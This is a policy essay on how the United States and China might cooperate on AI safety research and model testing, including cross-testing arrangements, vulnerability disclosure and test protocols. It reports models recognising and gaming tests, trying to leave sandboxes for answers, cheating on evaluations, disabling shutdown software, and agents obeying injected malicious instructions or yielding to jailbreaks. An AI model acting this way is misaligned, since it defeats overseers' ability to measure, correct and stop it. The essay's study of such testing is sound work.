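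Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing different topics in different settings. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and adversarial testing, but only for commercial product safety. Scholars and former officials would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power. This way, a dispute over testing models for weapons capabilities wouldn't have to stop engineers from agreeing on how to measure reliability.

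### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from both countries have also helped to write a shared list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University, drafted it before the meeting. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. They sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds.

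The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft; researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory; and members of several governments' AI safety institutes. All took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers.

The list has three parts. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the statistics of measurement, studies of AI's effects on real users, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers what happens after release, such as monitoring a model, switching it off and tracking copies of it.

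"Areas of mutual interest" are research and information that developers would benefit from sharing, even with competitors. Examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and warnings that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world. Boeing and Airbus similarly compete for orders but work together on aviation safety.

A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth part on measures for societal resilience, such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because incidents in the previous year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also sorts the research by policy area, including cyberattack, biological and chemical security, open-weight models and loss of control. Officials could use this arrangement more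 easily than a list of technical fields.

The list of contributors changed too. In 2025 it included nobody from China's large commercial AI developers, but in 2026 it included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. CAICT also sent researchers, which ties the document more closely to the Chinese government. The 2026 affiliations do not include CAISI, the American body most likely to run the tests.

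The 2026 contributors hope their work will inform research funding, but the 2026 Consensus describes itself as a scientific rather than a policy document, and it binds no funder or laboratory. It also reports that investment in capabilities still outpaces work on safety. Developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, it says, so agreement on what to study had not been enough to make companies use what they knew. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety made a more measurable request in 2023, calling on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

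### Screening each item for risk

Governments already have rules for research with foreign partners. Universities may have to check a partner against sanctions lists and look for military links, and American ones can consult a government list of controlled goods and technologies. Few of these rules deal with what is peculiar to a particular technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill that gap for AI safety by asking about four risks:

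- **More capable AI everywhere.** The research could make models more powerful in general, or easier to put to use, including for harmful purposes.
- **A relative gain for the rival.** The rival could learn more from the work than its partner does, and so reduce the partner's lead.
- **Exposure of other secrets.** A study of how AI might attack power grids, for instance, could require each side to describe its own grid.
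- **An opening for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both sides build, or misuse equipment that they share.

Capability spillover is the use of shared safety knowledge to make models more powerful rather than safer. It produces both general and relative gains in capability. A technique that improved every country's models equally would be a general gain but would leave the lead unchanged. A government might still object, either because it wanted the improvement for itself or because terrorists would benefit too.

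Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters.

| Area | Capability spillover | Other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Little, if a tool only confirms a claim already made | Details of chips or data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Little, because they write down shared knowledge | Few, if they avoid national-security detail | No access to systems, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
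| Infrastructure | Tools and computing power can serve other research | Details of national infrastructure | Tampering, or misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluation methods | Elicitation can improve a model, and scores can guide its developers | Knowledge of cyberattack or weapons | Joint tests may need privileged access to models |

They judge verification mechanisms and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. A verification mechanism confirms a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming that amount doesn't show a rival how to train a better model. Cooperation also helps because each government is more likely to accept a tool that its own engineers helped build. The partners could reduce the risk of a backdoor by developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

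Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, a standard for protecting model parameters from theft, or the outline of a company's safety framework. They mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so a partner has little to steal. The danger is political, because countries and companies have used international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

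Infrastructure and evaluation both contain safer parts, so their ratings are not a recommendation to avoid them. The UK's AI safety institute has published Inspect, a general software framework for running tests, and sharing such a framework reveals nothing about British networks. A test for false or biased answers needs no weapons knowledge. Research into the theory of evaluation is unlikely to reveal much about any current model.

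The paper rates areas in words, based on its contributors' judgement, and doesn't estimate how likely or how large any loss would be. Its lists of risks and areas are not meant to be complete. More importantly, it leaves the benefits of each area for later research. The example in the previous section weighed the saving from fewer accidents against the loss of prize, but the four questions cover only the loss. A harmless topic can pass easily even if it isn't very useful, while a risky exchange about biological tests might prevent far more damage.

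Its agreement with the two Singapore documents is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann contributed to all three, and Bucknall and Siddiqui each contributed to one of the Singapore editions. The documents show what a connected group of specialists thinks, and national security officials may set different limits.

### Can safety research be kept apart from capability research?

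The 2025 Singapore Consensus is limited to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A good example, cited in the 2026 Consensus, is an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model became more than ten times as resistant to later training in that subject as models with protections added after their initial training. The method makes a model safer by leaving out hazardous knowledge, so a rival that copied it would get a model that knew less about dangerous biology.

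Other methods improve safety and capability together. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. Elicitation can have the same effect. Testers found that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

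Research on how people and weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones is harder to classify. The 2026 Consensus warns that such methods could also help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor. It uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety.

The same document is less cautious about competition, saying that sharing much of what safety researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". But it also calls reliability and security concerns leading obstacles to the use of AI agents, and a company that solved those problems would sell more agents. Such research therefore has commercial value, and a rival government would count access to it as a gain.

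Sorting whole fields into "safety" and "capability" therefore doesn't work very well. It is more useful to ask what each result would teach the rival that it could not already read or soon discover. The answer depends on how far apart the two sides are. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in early October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year. When the gap is that small, the leader probably has fewer methods that its rival lacks, but it also has a smaller lead to lose.

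### Publishing, working in parallel or working together

Open publication is the simplest way to share research because it needs no agreement and neither side has to let the other's staff into its laboratories. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Unlike a design given to one rival, published research is also available to criminals.

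In parallel projects, each country studies the same question with its own staff, models and secrets, and shares only its conclusions or a description of its method. This protects hazardous details, but it duplicates the work, and neither side can easily tell whether the other did it properly. A joint project solves that problem by having both teams work together, but it gives a rival access it could misuse and a chance to plant backdoors. A government that wants to limit its risk would choose a joint project only where the result depends on both sides having taken part, such as a verification tool that both must trust.

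Joint research is already common outside government. American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017, China overtook the UK as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it kept that position. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. The data leave out 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete, so they cover none of the period since the two governments began discussing AI at their summits. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how useful the work was or whether it leaked anything.

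For government talks, Kyle Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and gradually add more. Each side could then see what the other does with harmless material before sharing anything sensitive.

### Test statistics

Suppose two laboratories each test the same model on 50 tasks drawn from the same large set, and the model solves 60% in one laboratory and 72% in the other. Chance alone could explain this 12-point difference, because its margin of error is about 18 points. With 500 tasks each, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same difference would give the laboratories reason to look for a real cause. Neither laboratory needs to see the other's tasks to calculate this.

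The 2025 Consensus lists better measurement as an important open problem. A test may measure skill at taking tests rather than the ability itself, predict poorly what happens outside the laboratory, or fail to capture an abstract quality such as deceptiveness. More precise results would let governments compare models with more confidence and set smaller safety margins.

Statistical methods for interpreting test scores pass the screen easily and are suited to open publication. They contain no weapons knowledge, and they improve a model only indirectly, by helping its developer measure progress better. Spillover begins when research moves from interpreting scores to raising them. The 2025 Consensus makes the same distinction, noting that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share even where rivals have a common interest in testing for them.

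Larger samples also can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being tested. The 2026 Consensus reports that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Testers in both countries could have this problem, so it is a good subject for the exchange Sheehan proposed.

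### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. If researchers could recognise the pattern of computation that accompanies deception, they might catch a model that gave falsely reassuring answers during a test. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on interpretability. The American documents expressed more optimism about using it to govern AI, while the Chinese ones more often described the opacity of models as a built-in problem. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, wrote of an "interpretability risk".

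The questions Bucknall and colleagues ask also apply to this field, though they did not assess it. Researchers who can find a concept inside a model can sometimes strengthen or weaken that concept. The knowledge that helps one developer suppress deception might help another improve a useful skill, or remove a model's refusals to help with an attack. A rival could gain a lot from a detailed map of one company's best model, but would probably gain little from general findings.

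Access is the larger difficulty, since this work normally requires the model's parameters. American companies are unlikely to give a Chinese laboratory the parameters of their best models, because the laboratory could copy them. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because teams in both countries can download the same model, work in parallel and publish what they find. The findings may not apply to the most capable closed models, although the 2026 Consensus estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind.

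The benefit of interpretability research is uncertain too. The 2025 Consensus set a goal of developing methods that outperform simpler tests, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A year later, some developers were using interpretability to supplement their tests, but the 2026 Consensus still called its unique practical value unclear. Rivals therefore give up little by sharing this research openly, but it is a weak candidate for the limited time in official talks.

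### Biological-risk tests

The cases for cooperation and for secrecy are both much stronger here. Some models already outperform experts with doctorates at helping to develop laboratory procedures for working with viruses, and several developers can no longer rule out that their models would give serious help with biological weapons. The 2026 Consensus says that a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years.

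One way to measure the danger is an uplift study. Researchers give similar tasks to two groups of people, let only one group use the model, and compare the results to see how much the model helps. Designing such a study is ordinary science, and the two countries could agree on how to recruit participants, how long to give them and how large a difference should count as a warning.

The contents of these tests, however, fail the screen because they expose weapons knowledge and may show a developer how to make a model better at dangerous biology. A good test has to contain realistic tasks and correct answers, which together could serve as instructions. The prompts that got the most help from a model and a report of which step became easiest would also be useful to an attacker. Publishing these details would be reckless, and a joint project would require each government to show a rival what its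 own specialists know.

Some related work carries less risk. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders in the same way in every country. The 2026 Consensus also describes filters that remove weapons-related text from training data as easy to share, because no developer benefits from having that text. This is true of filters that recognise broad subjects, but a precise filter might be less safe to share, since an attacker could use a detailed list of what to remove as a guide to what to look for.

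At first, neither government could reasonably accept more than parallel testing projects with a shared design. Each government would write its own tasks, run the study with its own specialists and tell the other only whether a model had crossed the agreed threshold. The other would have to take that answer largely on trust.

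## Deciding who tests whose models

Whether a government has to take its rival's test results on trust depends on who runs the tests. Each side could test only its own models and describe how it did so, or let the other side's testers examine a model before release. The table lists these two arrangements and three between them, in order of increasing access for outsiders.

| Arrangement | What each side learns | What it exposes | Who must consent | How it fails |
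|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tests its own models and compares methods | How the other looks for danger | Some elicitation techniques | The two governments and their specialists | Nobody can tell whether companies use the methods |
| Both run the same tests at home and exchange results | Scores on the same tasks | The tasks, and how close the race is | Both governments and the developers concerned | Selective reporting, or training on the tasks |
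| Each tests the other's public or open-weight models | Results that it measured itself | Weaknesses of the tested model | For open weights, nobody; for closed models, the developer | Unequal access, and use of the results as propaganda |
| A third country or neutral body tests both | Results from one tester, under the same conditions | Both sides' weaknesses, to the tester | Developers of closed models, and the tester's government | One side doubts that the tester is neutral |
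| Each gives the other access before release | Dangers that the developer can still fix | Unreleased abilities and release plans | The developers and both governments | Copying, leaks or a refusal to take part |

Rival powers can do much useful testing with only what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, which means pursuing a common goal separately. They can test each other's open-weight models without coordinating at all.

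### Tests at home

Comparing methods comes closest to the exchange Bessent said he expected. The Straits Times account of his speech mentions no offer of access to models. Chinese institutions already publish some of their methods, so the specialists would have a starting point.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the laboratory's yellow and red lines to recent models in seven risk areas. No model crossed any red line or the yellow line for cyberattack. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception. An American specialist could learn a lot by asking what result would have moved a model from yellow to red, and why.

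The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds 17 harder scenarios to its cyberattack test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own set of tests. Concordia AI also worked with Z.AI, a commercial developer, on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models.

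Good methods on paper don't show that companies use them. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results it could match to a particular model for 31 of them, and only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis didn't count American releases in the same way, so the figures don't show which country tests more. Still, an American official who had discussed testing methods could confirm little about their use from public documents.

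Exchanging results would give that official scores to compare. The two governments would agree on a set of tasks, and each would run them on its own country's models and send the other the scores. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so each American company would have to let it pass scores to Beijing. China would need similar permission or an order from a regulator. Each side would also have to show the other the tasks, and a developer that trained its model on them could raise its score without making the model better at anything else.

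Even accurate scores can mislead if a developer chooses which ones to report. In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests.

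| Test | Type | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyberattack exercises | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Translating programs; tasks not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
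| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles; tasks not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, but fell well behind on the two tests whose tasks its developer is unlikely to have seen. This pattern would be expected if the training data included public test tasks, though the tests also measure different skills. CAISI chose its whole set of tests before it had any results. Two governments that exchanged scores could commit to doing the same with little effort.

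### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help because DeepSeek publishes their parameters. A developer that does this in effect consents to testing by anyone, at any time. Testers can run the model on their own computers, where the developer never sees their questions. They can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, or retrain the model to find out how easily they can remove its refusals.

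CAISI's first such study, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives its main results:

- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
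- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.
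- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of cyberattack exercises, against 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Testers would have reached different conclusions depending on which language they used, so each side has a practical reason to want the other's specialists involved.

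To say how far apart the two countries are, CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the full set of answers. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI estimates the eight-month lag by comparing such scores with the release dates of earlier American models.

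That estimate is an equally weighted average of five fields, and only one of them, cyber, is a dangerous capability. A model could be eight months behind overall and much closer in the field that matters most to a particular government.

The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 focused on that field. Moonshot offered the model as a service from 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by the 27th. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released their results on the 23rd in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that an attacker has to cross in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

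| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly behind, but the size of the gap is less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The model's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model prevented the testers from running all the tests they wanted. They also stopped each run on the network after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A model that uses many tokens may reach that limit before it has got as far as it could.

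Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison exactly, because the testers didn't name the leading American models they compared with Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the American models.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust CAISI. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes that the American government called the models it tested "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek study as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The study also combined security tests with a test of political narratives, and the two countries could agree on what counts as a failure only in the security tests.

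CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. This suggests that its specialists report what they measure, however the results are presented in the press release.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that such results calm Washington, even though they consistently show American models ahead. Chinese officials might expect otherwise, but she found that people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or winning, on the theory that benchmarks miss some hidden advantage. Nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

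### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese testers can do much less to American models, but Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have both included them in evaluations, as have Chinese companies. In September 2026 Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai on whether they would try to leave a sandbox to find the answers to a test. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai's model was the most inclined to try and that Alibaba's own also made attempts. Alibaba didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded. Its comparison with the American models is more believable, though, because it published results that were unflattering to itself and to a Chinese competitor.

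The best American models are closed, which means customers send requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and never receive the parameters. The developer can read a tester's requests, close the account or replace the model during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in mainland China.

A bigger problem is that the public version comes with its safeguards switched on. In the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which requires the developers' cooperation. If a Chinese laboratory gave the public versions the same tasks, the models would probably refuse. The laboratory could measure how well the safeguards work, but it could not confirm that the models can take over a browser in about half of the 41 tasks. The United States can therefore measure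 the most dangerous abilities of both countries' models, while China can measure only those of its own.

This difference is likely to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. A Chinese tester who sends thousands of difficult requests can look much like a company trying to copy the model. Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives testers of evidence, since the reasoning sometimes shows that the model has detected a test.

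Chinese laboratories can freely test American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron, but these aren't the models that worry Beijing most. To make testing more equal, the United States could ask a developer to give named Chinese testers an account, with agreed limits on what they may ask the model. The developer would have to be willing, and American companies have found it difficult to reach an agreement even with each other.

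### Tests between American competitors

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

The companies looked more for bad tendencies than for dangerous skills. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help people misuse them, try to preserve themselves or undermine the tests and human oversight. They ran the tests in simulated settings with some external safeguards disabled. According to VentureBeat's summary, reasoning models from both companies resisted jailbreaks fairly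 well, but general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

The exercise shows that direct competitors can find and publish each other's weaknesses without obvious disaster. It also shows the limits of testing only released models. By the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5 and pointed to improvements in it, so the results described models the company was already replacing.

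The two companies then tried to make the arrangement more formal. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement earlier in the year. Under the proposed terms given in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a legally binding contract would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised to keep no data from the tests.

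Accounts of what happened next differ. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal. It quoted coverage that called the reasons "unknown".

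Ehsan suggests three possible reasons. A tester learns where a competitor's model is strong and where it fails. The tester can also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Finally, a company that releases its model despite a written warning creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Elon Musk, who supports tests between companies, has said the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

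These are Ehsan's guesses, and the 2025 exercise counts against some of them. The companies accepted the risk of copying then, and no such contract was reported. Liability fits the timing better, because by 2026 the models could do more damage and the new agreement would have been binding. Whatever the reason, a Chinese and an American company would face the same worries with less protection. OpenAI could go to an American court if it suspected Anthropic of keeping its data, but a Chinese and an American developer have no obvious court in which to enforce a promise not to keep each other's data.

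### A tester in a third country

A developer that won't let a rival test its model may still let someone else do it. UK AISI has measured the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023, and tests both closed American models and open Chinese ones. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs at "The Last Ones".

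On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse on the simulated network, scoring below an American model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

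Many governments could pay for the computing. One run at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Access to closed models without their safeguards, and staff who can design the tests, are much harder to get.

Britain is also a close American ally, and it published the Kimi K3 results jointly with CAISI. Beijing could reasonably suspect that whatever British testers learn about a Chinese model reaches Washington. Singapore, where both Consensus meetings took place, might be easier for China to accept, but American developers would have to trust its testers with models they won't open to the public. A neutral country would also come under pressure from both sides whenever its results embarrassed one of them.

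Private testers avoid some of this. The American start-up Gray Swan tracks 17 indicators of risk across American and Chinese models, pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. In one test it measured how often models cheated to get a high score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time. Models from both countries were among the worst, including open-weight models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot and America's Nvidia, and two closed American models, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia, so a Chinese reader might want to know more about its finances.

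Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through the public API, without money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek. In 39% of trials the model disabled software that was about to shut it down, but this fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes Fangcun's report as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. If an American group ran the same tests on the model and got similar results, each side would have some evidence that the other's private testers are honest, without any agreement by governments.

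Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness was close to zero in Chinese models a few months earlier and has since nearly reached American levels. A neutral tester has no advantage here, because the model may behave better for any tester it recognises.

### Access before release

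All the tests described so far were done on models the public could already use. Testing before release is better because a developer who learns of a serious danger then still has time to retrain the model, add safeguards or withhold it. Once an open-weight model's parameters are published, the developer can't change or recall the copies. The Kimi K3 test came close to a pre-release test, since its results appeared four days before the parameters were due to be published, but Moonshot published them anyway.

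The Caixin essay on the dialogue's next steps argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should also discuss what developers must do before release. It adds that a belief that has become US policy is an obstacle to this. Agreeing on these requirements would be much easier than giving a rival access to models. Each government could require that its own testers test models before release, and tell the other government that the tests had taken place.

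Real access would show the rival a model it doesn't yet know about, what that model can do and roughly when it will be released. The developer, its government and the visiting testers' government would all have to agree, and any delay would hurt the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their proposed contract, even though they work under the same laws. OpenAI has said it would support giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but that offer doesn't extend to a rival government.

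The Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, offers a partial precedent. Its members allowed one another to make unarmed flights over their territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand, limit it to agreed sensors or supply its own plane instead, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. A developer could likewise keep the model on its own computers and run the foreign testers' tasks there. The testers would then need proof that the developer had run the right model, and it isn't yet clear that anyone could provide it without revealing more than the developer would like. Pre-release access between the United States and China is an idea for later, after the two sides have tried the less demanding arrangements.

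### Telling the other side about a weakness

Testers can find two kinds of weakness, and each needs a different response. A model vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as refusals that certain wording can get past. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary software, such as a browser, which testers may come across because models have become good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

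The developer of a closed model controls every copy, so a private warning lets it fix the weakness for all users. Publishing the method before the fix would mainly help attackers. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, which is a reason to warn those companies privately too.

An open-weight developer can fix a weakness only in its next version. Anyone can keep using the old one, so a published jailbreak may remain useful to attackers for years. Businesses that have built services on the model still need to know about the weakness, since they can add their own filters. The tester can help them by publishing how often the safeguards fail and withholding the exact method. CAISI's finding that a jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's safeguards 94% of the time gave attackers little help, because that jailbreak was already common.

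To fix a software vulnerability, the maker has to write a patch and users have to install it. Warning the maker privately almost always helps defenders, but a public warning helps them only if most users can protect themselves before attackers build a working exploit. Models are shortening the time attackers need. On ExploitBench, the best American models turned about half of the known flaws into full control of the target. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which UK AISI regards as the time defenders have to prepare before such skill is available to everyone without safeguards. Defenders can use models too. The 2026 update from Shanghai AI Laboratory describes a system in which one team of AI agents attacks software and another repairs it.

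Governments don't always want a software flaw repaired, since their own spies may be using it. They also want to hear about flaws first. Chinese rules introduced in 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Z.ai used to publish a list of flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, all of which it said were already public. Colville reports that the company later took the list down and now says it will publish new findings through state databases.

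Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests an American model and the model breaks into a browser through a flaw that nobody knew about. The developer needs to know what its model can do, and the browser's maker needs to know about the flaw. Neither government needs the details before the maker has a patch. The two sides could agree in advance that testers will always tell the maker first. China's rules would let a laboratory tell a foreign maker but not give the details to CAISI.

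## Making test results comparable

In the autumn of 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same school mathematics problems to the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The American and British institutes reported scores of about 96% and 95%, while Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before being cut off. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which ran the exercise.

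If allied testers got different results, they could find out why by inspecting each other's files. American and Chinese testers may be unwilling to do that, so they would have to agree on the details of their methods before the test. Otherwise they could mistake a difference in method for a difference between models, or suspect each other of changing the numbers.

### Writing the protocol

A test protocol is a written agreement on how to run a test. This invented example is for two governments that want to know how well a model could attack a company's network.

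| What the testers fix | Example of an agreed rule |
|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal who already has a foothold in an office network uses an agent to take it over |
| Tasks | Three simulated networks, one of them new to every developer |
| Model version | One named version, on one named host, unchanged until the test ends |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Test harness | One common program for all models, then a second round in each developer's own |
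| Elicitation budget | 100 million tokens a run, and two weeks of staff time to improve the prompts |
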